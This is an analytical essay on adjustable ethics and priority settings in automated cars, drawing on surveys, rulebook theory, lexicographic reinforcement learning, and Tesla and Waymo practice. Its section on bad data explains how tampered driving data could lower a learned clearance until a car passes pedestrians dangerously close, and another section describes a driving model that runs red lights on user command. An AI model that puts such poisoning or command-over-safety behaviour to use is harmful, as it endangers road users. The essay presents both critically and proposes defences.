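Switching from impartial to selfish lowers the first user's risk from 10 to 9 if the second user is impartial, and from 12 to 11 if the second is selfish. The second user has the same incentive to switch. But if both switch, each faces a risk of 11, compared with 10 if both had stayed impartial.

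Two people might notice that they are both safer if both choose impartial settings, and agree to do so. Among a million users, one user's selfish setting barely raises anyone else's risk, so nobody can detect it or retaliate. If a share f of users are selfish and the added risk is spread evenly, a selfish user's risk is 9 + 2f and an impartial user's is 10 + 2f. Once more than half are selfish, even the selfish users face a higher risk than the 10 they would face if everyone were impartial.

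Pan's slides include an example from the original paper. Three people travel in two cars, each person is equally likely to be in any of the seats, and everyone in one of the cars must die. An impartial setting always sacrifices the person travelling alone, so one person dies. Under selfish settings, the car that gets to decide saves its own occupants. If either car is equally likely to decide, one person dies half the time and two die the other half, an average of 1.5 deaths. Someone who doesn't know which seat she will have therefore has a one in three chance of dying under the impartial setting and a one in two chance under selfish settings.

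Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require every car to minimise harm to everyone affected. They argue that this is in each user's own interest, even though the car might sacrifice her.

Insurance could be an alternative to a mandate. In the invented example, a selfish setting adds two deaths per million to other people's risk. Using the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for a statistical life, that added risk comes to about $23 a year, and the user's own gain in safety to about $12. A $23 surcharge would deter anyone who valued her safety at the official rate. Anyone willing to pay more could still buy protection by putting others at greater risk, which is close to the setting in Lin's list that favours the rich.

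### When the dilemma disappears

The example produces a dilemma because a selfish setting lowers its owner's risk by 1 and raises the other user's by 2. If it raised the other user's risk by only 0.5, one selfish user would face a risk of 9 and the impartial one 10.5. If both were selfish, each would face 9.5, which is safer than the impartial setting, so there would be no dilemma and no reason to stop them.

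A selfish setting can't reduce total risk if the impartial setting already minimises total harm and the car estimates the risks correctly. An impartial car would already protect its passenger whenever doing so reduced her risk by more than it increased the risk to others. A selfish car acts differently only when protecting her increases the risk to others by at least as much as it reduces her own.

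A different mandatory setting can remove the dilemma. Suppose the law puts people outside the car first, so that the car in the earlier emergency hits the wall. A passenger who could make it cross the line instead would cut her own risk from 60% to 5% and raise the oncoming driver's from 0% to 45%. If most cases were like this, giving users that choice would save lives, and if each user were as likely to be the oncoming driver as the passenger, it would make all of them safer. Anyone arguing for a mandatory setting therefore has to specify which one.

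It also matters who bears the added risk. In the two-user example, each user suffers from the other's selfishness, but much of the harm in real traffic would fall on pedestrians. If everyone in a car were selfish and a share c of the added risk fell on other people in cars, each car user's risk would be 10 − 1 + 2c. When c is below one half, this is less than 10, so car users as a group would gain from selfish settings, while people who never ride in cars would face more risk. Most people both ride and walk, so some of the harm would come back to them as pedestrians. But for those who mostly drive, the case for an impartial setting would have to rest on fairness to pedestrians, because selfish settings would make these drivers safer.

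Surveys can't measure how much risk a selfish setting shifts to others. The best evidence so far is the comparison by Geisslinger and colleagues. Their calculated risks suggest that a selfish setting adds more risk for others than it removes for the owner, but their simulated crashes didn't confirm this.

A collision changes a pedestrian's speed far more than the car's, and the pedestrian has no seat belt or airbag. A manoeuvre that moves danger from a passenger to a pedestrian will therefore often do more harm than it prevents, although this depends on what the car would otherwise hit. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns that a system built to reduce the number of crashes could move risk from people in vehicles to vulnerable road users, and the crash total would still look like an improvement.

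### What people approve of and what they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) tested whether people want for themselves what they think is right for everyone. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints their paper with notes. They ran six online surveys with 1,928 people in the United States, who were paid 25 cents each. Ratings in the table are out of 100. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals for an average rating, and other ratings are medians.

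| Survey | Moral approval | Buying and regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (182 people) | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians | Not asked |
| 2 (451) | Only 23% approved of the sacrifice to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved | Not asked |
| 3 (259) | 54–66 for the sacrifice, even with a family member in the car | Likelihood of buying: 19 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
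| 4 (267) | 50 points for the morality of a car that sacrifices its passenger to save ten, and 50 for other people having one | 33 points for buying one |
| 5 (376) | 70 for the sacrifice | 33–46 for enforcing it by law, in the most favourable case |
| 6 (393) | Above the midpoint | Likelihood of buying: 21 if the government requires the sacrifice, 59 if it doesn't |

People think a car that minimises deaths is more moral and are glad for others to have one, but they are less keen to buy or ride in one themselves. People facing a prisoner's dilemma would answer this way. They aren't necessarily being hypocritical, because someone can sincerely support a rule for everyone and still not want to be the only one who follows it. But in the last two surveys, many people didn't want the rule for everyone either.

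The surveys don't show that people want an adjustable setting, because no respondent had the option of a car with one. A car without government regulation isn't the same thing, since its manufacturer might have fixed the choice. The scenarios also left no uncertainty about who would die. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan caution that the answers reflect public feeling at the start of a new issue and may change.

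If the purchase figures are roughly right, they weaken the case for a mandate. Suppose people in human-driven cars face a risk of 20, compared with 10 in impartial automated cars and 11 in selfish ones. Switching lowers a person's risk by 10 under a mandate and by 9 under free choice, so the mandate saves more lives only if more than 90% as many people switch under it. If unavoidable choices between lives are so rare that selfish settings raise the risk only to 10.1, that threshold rises to 99%. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan make the same argument without numbers, warning that a rule meant to save lives could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the adoption of safer cars.

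However, how likely people say they are to buy a car is a poor forecast of sales. They answered immediately after reading about a car that would kill them, while an actual buyer would also be thinking about price and convenience. People who hail driverless taxis don't buy the car.

### The 44% poll

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, polled readers about Millar's tunnel in Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014). Asked who should decide, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% manufacturers or designers. Lin cites the 44% as wanting a personal ethics setting and the 12% as favoring the manufacturer, but leaves out the 33% who chose lawmakers, which makes support for a personal setting look stronger than it was.

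Just over 110 people answered the poll, and 93 of them were men. The sample wasn't random, and even in a random sample of that size, the gap between 44% and 33% could easily be due to chance. Millar's article arguing that users should decide linked to the poll, so some people probably answered after reading only his side.

The same poll found that 64% would have the car hit the child and 36% would have it hit the wall. Bracanović uses the first figure as evidence that personal settings would mostly be selfish. But more than a third said they would give up their own lives, and about half of each group found the question easy. Robohub's readers may not represent anyone else, but their answers are a reason to doubt that everyone would choose the same setting.

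### Surveys about risk instead of certain death

In a later survey, Krügel and his colleagues showed a representative sample in Germany an interactive picture of traffic situations and asked how an automated car should drive. The answers differed significantly from what a car would do if it only tried to avoid collisions. People were also willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users, so the researchers suggest that the social dilemma may be less severe when the choice is about risk. Someone who would refuse to die for a stranger may happily accept a slightly higher risk to give a cyclist more room. But the researchers asked how cars should drive, not which car people would buy, and the earlier gap appeared when people were asked about buying.

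Surveys in Britain and Japan found that people in both countries were less willing to buy a car with a mandatory setting than one that gave them a choice. Most British respondents wanted the car to save the most lives or their own family, while Japanese respondents preferred to save pedestrians. If these differences are real, a single international standard would suit one country better than the other.

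People may also judge automated cars by a different standard from human drivers. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) describes an experiment by Meder and colleagues in which a car suddenly encounters a pedestrian and must stay on course or swerve. The analysis included 872 of the 1,648 participants. When they chose a general rule for such situations, "never swerve" was consistently more popular for automated cars than for human drivers. None of the knob's three positions follows that rule, since each would make the car swerve in some situations.

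Researchers still disagree about how much weight such answers should have. Hölzer reviews a 2025 book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who want regulators to combine public opinion with moral theory. Hölzer broadly supports this but says they overlook what engineers can build. A car that can drive itself in one environment may be unable to in another, and surveys about cars with perfect knowledge can mislead people about what real ones can do.

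### A default with limits, or no setting at all

Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, compares personal and mandatory settings and argues for a combination in which the law requires a default setting that users can change within limits. He draws on research into choice architecture, which studies how the presentation of options, including which one is the default, affects what people choose.

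An impartial default could achieve much of what a mandate would if most people keep it. In the invented example with many users, average risk is 10 when everyone uses the impartial setting and 11 when everyone uses the selfish one. If only a fifth of users switched to selfish, the average would be 10.2. But those who switched would gain at the expense of those who didn't, and more people might switch once they realised this.

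The limits on what users can choose matter more than the default setting. A regulator could let users turn the knob from impartial towards altruist but not towards egoist. This would respect the strongest part of Millar's argument, since a passenger could give up her own protection but couldn't take anyone else's. It would also avoid the prisoner's dilemma, because nobody could gain by moving away from the default. But it wouldn't win over buyers who want a car that puts them first, and the other people in the car would still need a say.

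Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that a selfish personal setting uses pedestrians merely as a means to the passenger's survival, since they never agreed to it. In his view, a mandatory setting does the same to whoever the state decides to sacrifice, and it takes the moral decision away from individuals. He adds a utilitarian objection, comparing mandatory settings to a lottery that kills healthy people to give their organs to several dying patients. Such a lottery might save lives, but it would make everyone afraid. He proposes a car with no rules for choosing one life over another.

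Such a car would still have to do something in an emergency. If it brakes in its lane, the people in front of it bear the risk, whether or not its designers thought of this as an ethical choice. But it doesn't deliberately select a victim, and some people will think that difference matters. Hölzer also favours braking over evasive action as the default in crash scenarios. A simple rule like this would make the knob unnecessary, because it leaves the passenger nothing to set in an emergency.

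Krügel and his co-authors point out that automated cars distribute risk between road users in regular traffic, and that a rule like "hit the brakes" can't avoid this. A car that keeps further from a lorry to protect its passenger may pass closer to a cyclist on the other side. A passenger with no control over emergencies could therefore still shift risk onto other people through settings that seem to concern only comfort or speed.

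## Which changes to the order preserve safety, and which undo it?

A control that changes the order need not put every priority at risk. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of edit to a rulebook keep every strict preference it already contains. If the original rulebook makes one outcome better than another, so does the edited one. The edits are:

1. Ranking two rules that were unranked against each other.
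2. Merging two rules of equal rank into one. The merged score must rise whenever one of the old scores rises and the other stays the same or rises too, so a sum with positive weights qualifies.
3. Adding a new rule below all the others.

The first edit, ranking two unranked rules, preserves existing preferences between outcomes because it leaves all the existing priorities in place. A preferred outcome may break one rule more badly than the alternative, but only if it does better on some higher-ranked rule, and that rule still ranks higher after the edit. The preference can't become a tie either, because two outcomes tie only if they have the same score on every rule.

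### Four paths past a stationary vehicle

Censi and colleagues' earlier example of a car approaching a stationary vehicle shows what the edits can and can't change. In the simplest form of the example, a path scores 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't.

| Path | Blocked | Leaves lane | Too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second |
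| Cross the boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | Third |
| Cross it on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The original order puts blockage first and length last, but doesn't rank lane keeping and clearance against each other. The next table shows the two ways to rank them, followed by two swaps that involve the top rule, worked out from the same scores.

| Order of rules | Paths from best to worst |
|---|---|
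| Blockage, lane keeping, clearance, length | Squeeze, cross, longer cross, stay behind |
| Blockage, clearance, lane keeping, length | Cross, longer cross, squeeze, stay behind |
| Lane keeping, blockage, clearance, length | Squeeze, stay behind, cross, longer cross |
| Length, then the others in any order | Stay behind, squeeze, cross, longer cross |

Filling the gap either way changes which path ranks first, but it keeps the preferences that the original order already contained. Staying behind still ranks last because the other three paths all avoid the blockage, and the shorter crossing still ranks above the longer one.

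Going from the first row to the second is a swap that reverses the preference between squeezing past and both crossing paths. The three edits never reverse a preference, so no series of them can make this swap. To move between the rows, a user has to return to the original order and fill the gap the other way.

The last two rows break preferences that the original order did contain. With lane keeping on top, staying behind ranks above both crossing paths, so the car stays stuck if the gap is too narrow to squeeze through. With length on top, it stays stuck even if there is room. Here the result is only a delay, but in the obstacle scene, moving delay above collision made the car hit the obstacle.

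### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem protects whatever preferences are in the original order. If a manufacturer doesn't rank progress against clearance from pedestrians, a passenger can put progress first without violating the theorem's conditions. Whoever writes the original order must therefore rank every pair of priorities whose order users mustn't be able to choose.

It also helps to check each new setting against the original order instead of the previous user's setting. One passenger can then undo another's choice between lane keeping and clearance, but neither passenger can change the priorities ranked above those two.

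Merging rules introduces a weight, which needs as much attention as the order. In another of Censi and colleagues' experiments, a car has to move into the left lane before an intersection, but a stationary vehicle is in the way. One rule penalises changing lanes too near the intersection, and another of equal rank penalises turning away from the direction of the lane. The researchers merged them as

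merged score = lane-change score + c × turning score

and found that the car's path depended on c. At c = 0, the theorem no longer applies, because a path that turns less sharply and is otherwise identical would no longer be better. Any positive c is acceptable, whether it is 0.001 or 1,000. If a rulebook gave equal rank to hitting pedestrians and hitting vehicles, someone could merge the two rules with a weight of 0.001 on pedestrians and still satisfy the theorem.

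The third edit, adding a rule, preserves all existing preferences only if the new rule goes at the bottom of the order. Suppose a passenger adds a rule against driving over potholes. At the bottom, it affects only the choice between paths that tie on every other rule. Above lane keeping, it can make the car leave its lane to avoid a pothole, and at the top it overrides the collision rule. Even ranking it equally with the lowest existing rule, say comfort, erases some preferences, because a smooth path with a pothole would no longer beat a rougher path without one. Each new rule must therefore go below the previous one, which gives people who add rules earlier priority over those who add them later.

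### Swaps below the safety rules

One compromise is to lock the safety rules at the top and let users reorder the rest. If the car compares scores exactly, reordering the lower rules can't worsen its score on the top rule, because the car always starts by discarding every path that doesn't have the best top score. But this protects people only from the risks that the top score measures.

Suppose a car can pass a pedestrian at 1.5 metres, or at 0.2 metres and save two seconds. If the top rule scores only predicted collisions, and the car predicts that the pedestrian will keep walking straight, both paths score zero on that rule. The car then leaves 1.5 metres if clearance ranks above progress, but 0.2 metres if a user swaps the two.

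Now suppose there is a 1% chance that she steps sideways and the car hits her at 50 km/h. A 75 kg person thrown forward at that speed gains about 7.2 kJ of energy. If the top rule scored expected energy, this risk alone would add 72 joules to the close path's score, and the car would reject that path however the user ranked clearance and progress.

Both published orders compared earlier place rules on clearance or predicted danger below the collision rules. A manufacturer that locks only the top group therefore lets users demote the rules on near misses. To prevent this, it must lock those rules too or include the risks they cover in the top score. A learned Q-value for collisions can include such risks, but only if pedestrians in the simulator sometimes step sideways.

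### The most a swap can cost

Tolerances create another problem because they let a lower goal reduce the value of a higher one by up to the full tolerance. At the junction with the blocked view, stopping had a safety value of −0.10 and creeping had −0.15, so both passed the safety filter with a tolerance of 0.1. The car creeps if progress comes second, but stops if comfort comes second and stopping is more comfortable. Swapping comfort and progress can therefore change the safety value by 0.05 even though safety stays on top.

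The bound from *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* limits this cost. Let J* be the best expected total that any policy can achieve on the safety goal, τ the tolerance and γ the discount factor. Before the swap, the car's total is at most J*. After the swap, it is at least J* − τ/(1 − γ), so

safety total before − safety total after ≤ τ/(1 − γ)

The limit on lost safety is the same for every order with safety on top, so rearranging all the lower goals has the same worst-case limit as a single swap. The small tolerance calculated earlier keeps the total loss within 0.01. If a collision scores −1, a loss of 0.01 is equivalent to an extra 1% chance of an immediate crash, which is still far too high for one trip.

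The limit holds only under several conditions:

- The bound's own conditions hold: a finite problem, limited rewards, discounting and endless exploration.
- Safety stays first and its tolerance stays the same.
- The car has trained under the new order for long enough to approach the bound.

No car that estimates its Q-values with a neural network meets all of these conditions, so for a real car the formula is a guide to how the possible loss grows. For example, doubling the tolerance doubles the possible loss, so the tolerance setting needs its own limits even if the order is locked.

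The goal that moves down is less protected than safety. The bound covers only the top two goals, so a user who moved clearance from second place to third would remove its bound.

Censi and colleagues' proof covers only exact comparisons of scores, so a manufacturer that combines their three edits with tolerances can't assume that the edits will preserve old preferences.

### Changing the order after training

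Even a permitted order may not work in a car that trained under a different one, because its stored Q-values still depend on the old order. Suppose the order is safety, progress, comfort, and one possible road leads to a place where the car can merge or wait. Both actions pass the safety filter.

| Action | Progress Q-value | Comfort Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | 4 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 5 |

During training, progress ranks above comfort, so the car's value estimates are based on merging. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no reward on the way, the road has a progress value of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and a comfort value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

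If a passenger then ranks comfort above progress, the car will wait when it gets there. The road's true values are now 0 for progress and 4.5 for comfort, but the stored values are still 3.6 and 0.9. If another road is equally safe and has a comfort value of 2, the car takes that one because 2 is higher than the stored 0.9, even though the first road would now give the passenger much more comfort.

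In lexicographic Q-learning, the safety values stay correct when someone reorders the goals below safety. The update for safety, the top goal, covers all actions, so it doesn't depend on their order. SARSA, another update rule in the same paper, lacks this advantage because it learns from the action the car actually takes next, so reordering the lower goals can make its safety values wrong. If someone moves progress above safety, the safety values become too optimistic under either rule, because they are based on more cautious driving than the car now does.

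With a neural network, the new order may also take the car into situations that were rare in training, where the network's safety estimates are poor. A manufacturer could try retraining the network for each order it offers, training a single network that takes the order as an input, or leaving the order out of training, as in one version of Pr-IQN.

### How many orders would need testing?

A planner doesn't need retraining when the order changes, but someone still has to test how it drives under each order. Chang and colleagues' seven groups of rules have 5,040 possible strict orders, and 720 of them keep the safety-critical group first.

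The search for failures in 227 scenes took roughly 38 hours for one driving program, at about 20 seconds a run. Repeating it on one computer would take 3.1 years for 720 orders and almost 22 years for 5,040. A hundred computers could finish the 720 orders in less than two weeks, so a company could run tests of this size.

But 30 variations of each scene are far too few to show that crashes are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below one in a million trips, a car needs about three million trips without a collision. Testing all 720 orders this way would take more than two billion trips. If users could also change the order while driving, there would be 720 × 719 = 517,680 possible switches from one order to another.

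Old test results can't replace all of this work. A computer can quickly rescore recorded drives under a new order, but the car was following the old order in those drives, so the scores don't show how it would drive under the new one.

A short menu would be much easier to test. A manufacturer could let users swap only neighbouring groups, a restriction that Chang and colleagues used when fitting orders to people's choices. With safety fixed first, the other six groups form five neighbouring pairs. Allowing users one such swap would give six orders to test, including the original, and the benchmark would take nine or ten days on one computer.

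### Driving styles made of weights

Some designers offer different driving styles by changing weights instead of an order. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act*, do this with CoPhy, a driving model whose training reward includes a weighted sum of five scores. The scores for avoiding collisions and staying in the drivable area each have a weight of 1 in every version. The other three weights vary:

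| Version | Progress weight | Time-to-collision weight | Comfort weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and efficiency | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Comfort and safety | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The researchers tested all three on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded traffic. Results are out of 100, and higher is better in every column.

| Version | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort | Overall |
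|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and efficiency | 98.1 | 96.2 | 86.6 | 92.5 | 99.9 | 90.4 |
| Balanced | 99.0 | 98.2 | 85.3 | 96.8 | 100 | 91.4 |
| Comfort and safety | 99.0 | 98.5 | 81.1 | 97.0 | 100 | 90.9 |

The speed version gained only 1.3 points of progress over the balanced version, and its shortfalls from a perfect safety score grew. The shortfall rose from 1.0 to 1.9 points on collisions, from 1.8 to 3.8 on staying in the drivable area, and from 3.2 to 7.5 on time to collision.

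Wu and colleagues say the speed version maintains baseline safety, and they kept the collision and drivable-area weights fixed for this purpose. But in a weighted sum, a fixed weight protects a goal only if the other weights stay small. Each score runs from 0 to 1, so progress can add at most 0.4 in the balanced version, too little to offset the 1 point lost in a collision. In the speed version, it can add up to 1.0, which is enough to offset that loss. The hurried passenger in the obstacle scene had the same effect when she raised only the weight on delay.

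The overall score falls by only one point, so it reflects little of this. Wu and colleagues give no error bars, so some of the difference in collisions may be chance, but all three safety scores moved in the same direction. The comfort-and-safety version is also a poor trade-off on these figures. It scores 4.2 points lower on progress than the balanced version, for a gain of at most 0.3 points on any safety measure and no measurable gain in comfort.

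These weights act during training and produce three separate policies, so a passenger can't adjust the weights on the road. That makes testing easier, because a manufacturer could compare the three versions before selling any of them and drop the speed version.

### Commands that come before safety

Users can also change CoPhy's behaviour while it drives by giving it instructions in ordinary language. The software generates many possible paths and measures how well each one matches the instruction. It discards those that score below a threshold, then picks the remaining path with the highest "physical score". This amounts to ranking the user's command above the physical score.

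In one demonstration, a car is slowing for a red light when the user says the situation is urgent and tells it to run the light. The car accelerates through the intersection. In another demonstration, the car drives past a stop sign at the user's request. Wu and colleagues present this as a useful capability and say that the software still enforces physical safety through its predictions.

That reassurance is weak, because the second stage can only choose among the paths the first stage leaves. If every path that obeys the command is dangerous, the car still takes one of them. The physical score is also a doubtful safeguard, because the researchers trained it to favour paths close to the one a human expert drove, and they acknowledge that it doesn't explicitly measure safety. They set the threshold at 0.7, although the driving scores were best at 0.6, because a higher threshold makes the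 car follow commands more strictly. They show pictures of the commanded drives but report no collision rates for them.

Reversing the two stages would be safer. The car would first discard every path that exceeded a risk limit or broke a protected traffic rule, then choose the remaining path that best matched the command. It would still change lanes on command, but it wouldn't run a red light.

### Ambulances and weak brakes

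Some vehicles have good reason to break traffic rules. In Chang and colleagues' example, an ambulance could drive against the flow of traffic if progress ranked above road compliance. This reordering is a swap, so the edit theorem offers no protection, although the collision rules can stay at the top.

Under a strict ranking, this exception is probably broader than anyone wants. If progress ranked above staying on the correct side of the road, the ambulance would drive a kilometre on the wrong side to save half a second. A narrower exception would keep the order and change the rule, for example by not counting a short stretch on the wrong side as a violation when the ambulance has its siren on and is passing a queue. The theorem doesn't cover changes to a rule's score either, so this change would need its own tests, but they could focus on that one manoeuvre.

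A passenger having a heart attack may have as much reason to hurry as a patient in an ambulance. But the car can't easily check her claim, and without a siren, other drivers don't know to make way. The car could still give up comfort for speed within the limit, head for the nearest hospital, or call an ambulance, all without running a red light.

Reordering can create a danger even when it is meant to add protection, as in Chang and colleagues' seemingly less controversial example of a car with weak brakes. If clearance moves above road compliance, a car that can't stop quickly may cross the centre line to keep its distance from something in its own lane. Driving more slowly and requiring a larger gap in front would compensate for the brakes without changing the order.

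Temporary exceptions also have to end safely. If an ambulance goes off duty while overtaking a queue in the oncoming lane, returning to the normal order immediately would make its position a serious violation, and the quickest way to correct that may be to squeeze into a small gap. The software should wait until the ambulance is back on its own side before restoring the normal order.

### Can bad data get past a fixed safety rule?

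Users can also affect a car's behaviour indirectly, through the driving data it learns from. Censi and colleagues claim that if fixed safety rules rank highest, learning the minimum clearance from this data never compromises safety, "not even with adversarial data", meaning data that someone has tampered with to cause harm. They offer no proof or experiment to support this.

An attacker who changes the lower rules can't make the car accept a worse predicted collision if the attacker's data can't affect the top rules, the car's predictions or the paths it considers, and if the car compares scores exactly. Under these conditions, the car always chooses a path with the best available top score.

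But the attacker can still bring the car dangerously close to people. In Censi and colleagues' overtaking experiment, the clearance score is

clearance score = the larger of 0 and (minimum clearance − actual clearance)

With a minimum clearance of 1 metre, a path that leaves 0.1 metres scores 0.9 for its shortfall and a path that leaves 1.2 metres scores 0, so the car chooses the wider one if they tie on every higher rule. If an attacker fills the data with close passes until the learned minimum falls to 0.1 metres, both paths score 0. If they also tie on lane keeping, the car takes the closer path because it is shorter. The collision rule doesn't prevent this, since neither path includes a predicted collision.

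Raising the minimum clearance can also be dangerous. If it rises to 5 metres and clearance ranks above lane keeping, the car will cross into the next lane to avoid obstacles it could have passed safely in its own.

With tolerances, tampering with goals can use up the whole allowance on safety, just as swapping them can. A shared neural network is even more vulnerable to tampering. In Pr-IQN, corrupted training data for comfort could change the car's estimates of collision risk unless the designers first freeze the shared part of the network.

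Designers can block the attack on clearance by limiting what the car can learn. For example, they could add a fixed rule, directly below the collision rules, that the car must stay at least 0.5 metres from other road users, and let it learn only clearances between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Tampered data could then make the car too timid or less considerate, but it couldn't lower the minimum to 0.1 metres.

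## What may drivers, fleet operators and manufacturers change today?

Tesla lets drivers choose from a menu of driving styles, and Waymo has made its robotaxis more assertive through software updates. Neither company publishes a ranking of its software's goals, and the software might not use one. Outsiders can confirm that the cars behave differently, but they can't confirm whether the priorities behind that behavior have changed.

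Tesla and Waymo are in different legal positions. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver assistance. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person has to watch the road and step in when necessary. Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, which makes them automated driving. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation of FSD, it wrote in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that the driver of a driver-assistance system remains "fully responsible at all times" for driving, including obeying traffic law.

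### The rolling-stop setting

In October 2020, Tesla released software that let some cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for this. The driver had to enable the function in the profile settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. There could be no relevant moving cars nearby, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. The car needed a clear enough view, and every road into the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop.

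Tesla later tied the rolling-stop function to named profiles. InsideEVs reports that Average and Assertive allowed rolling stops, while Chill kept a larger following distance and changed lanes less often. Fox Business' *Tesla recalling 54,000 Full Self-Driving vehicles that may run stop signs* quotes the Assertive profile's message, which listed a smaller following distance, more frequent lane changes and possible rolling stops. A driver who chose Assertive only for more frequent lane changes therefore also got the other two.

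Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then decided to disable the rolling-stop function through a recall of 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the function, but acknowledged in the recall report that entering an all-way stop without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. The seven conditions made the function a narrow exception, like the one suggested earlier for an ambulance, but it still broke traffic law.

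A larger recall in February 2023 covered 362,758 vehicles. Fortune (2023) reports that the FSD software could behave unsafely around intersections and did not always follow speed limits. This recall concerned the software as a whole, not a setting drivers had chosen.

### From Sloth to Mad Max

An earlier edition of Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes three profiles and a separate control for the percentage by which the car may exceed the speed limit. Version 14, released in October 2025, replaced that control with five speed profiles. The next table gives the profile descriptions from a later edition of the manual.

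| Profile | What Tesla says the car does |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Keeps to slower lanes and makes few lane changes |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than in Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

According to the release notes copied in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a more assertive profile also has a higher maximum speed. The documented differences are therefore in speed and lane use. The descriptions don't cover following distance, yellow lights or the room the car leaves a pedestrian, and nothing in them shows that Mad Max ranks progress above safety. It may aim for a higher speed and leave everything else the same. The higher speed would still matter to anyone the car hit, because a car going 10% faster has 21%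 more kinetic energy.

An update can also make a profile behave quite differently, so a driver can't be sure how the one she picks will drive next month. IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, describes some owners complaining that Standard drives too fast and others finding that Mad Max sometimes drives below the limit. Many owners want to set the speed themselves and let the profile control only the driving style. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, has called a maximum-speed control an "anti-pattern" and has no plans to bring it back. Drivers can no longer set the maximum speed, but they still pay the fine if the car speeds.

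The available settings vary by edition and country. One edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* has a speed offset and requires drivers to watch a tutorial and pass a quiz before using it. When version 14 reached Australia in June 2026, The Driven listed four profiles, none of them Mad Max.

In version 15, which Tesla began releasing in November 2026, driver monitoring is less strict in the higher-speed profiles, according to release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). It is unclear from the notes how much Tesla has relaxed it. This change matters more than driving style because, in driver assistance, the driver's attention is the main protection against the software's mistakes. If anything, a faster profile calls for stricter monitoring, since a car covers about 58 metres during a two-second glance away from the road at 65 mph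 and about 67 metres at 75 mph.

The same update lets the car slow down for speed cameras, and the driver can cancel this by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster profile. If she cancels twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows down there. This is a small example of a driver teaching her car to give less weight to a prompt to obey the law, though it matters only if the car was already speeding.

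Tesla's published safety figures don't show whether the faster profiles are more dangerous, because they don't separate Sloth from Mad Max. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports Tesla's count of about 6.0 million miles per major collision with FSD on, compared with 2.0 million for Teslas driven manually with their safety features on and 0.66 million for the average US driver. Nobody has independently audited these figures. Tesla also claims that version 15 handles safety-critical cases 25 times better, but doesn't say what it is comparing.

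### What the regulator has asked Tesla

NHTSA opened its investigation on 7 October 2025. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. Most of the reports describe cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. NHTSA holds drivers fully responsible, but it is also examining whether FSD does these things too unexpectedly for an attentive driver to intervene in time. If so, holding the driver responsible would do little to protect other people on the road.

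NHTSA contacted Tesla about the Mad Max profile separately from its investigation, after drivers reported on social media that the profile could exceed posted limits, according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025). In December the regulator sent Tesla a long list of questions. By then it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from manufacturers and four media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) covers the software version, location, speed and warnings in each incident, but not the speed profile. Unless Tesla volunteers that information, the answers won't show whether a faster profile makes violations more likely.

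NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 February to supply data on how much people use FSD. That investigation still appears to be at its preliminary stage. A separate investigation, into how FSD performs in glare and dust, moved to the more advanced engineering-analysis stage in March 2026 and covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

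Tesla also runs robotaxis, for which it can't point to a supervising driver in the same way. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a petition alleging that about 1,000 of them exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA opened a review of the petition on 9 October to decide whether to investigate. The petition included three video links and reported no crashes.

### How Waymo's cars became more assertive

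Waymo's cars used to have a reputation for extreme politeness, but that had changed by 2025. In June, SFist (2025) reported that they had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had almost cleared the road, which is technically against the rules. In December, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) described a pedestrian in San Francisco who was caught off guard when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed the front of it. Police in San Bruno had also stopped one for an illegal U-turn.

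Waymo confirmed the general change. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" and needed to do this to expand in San Francisco. He said cars that are too passive become disruptive. He would not comment on specific incidents.

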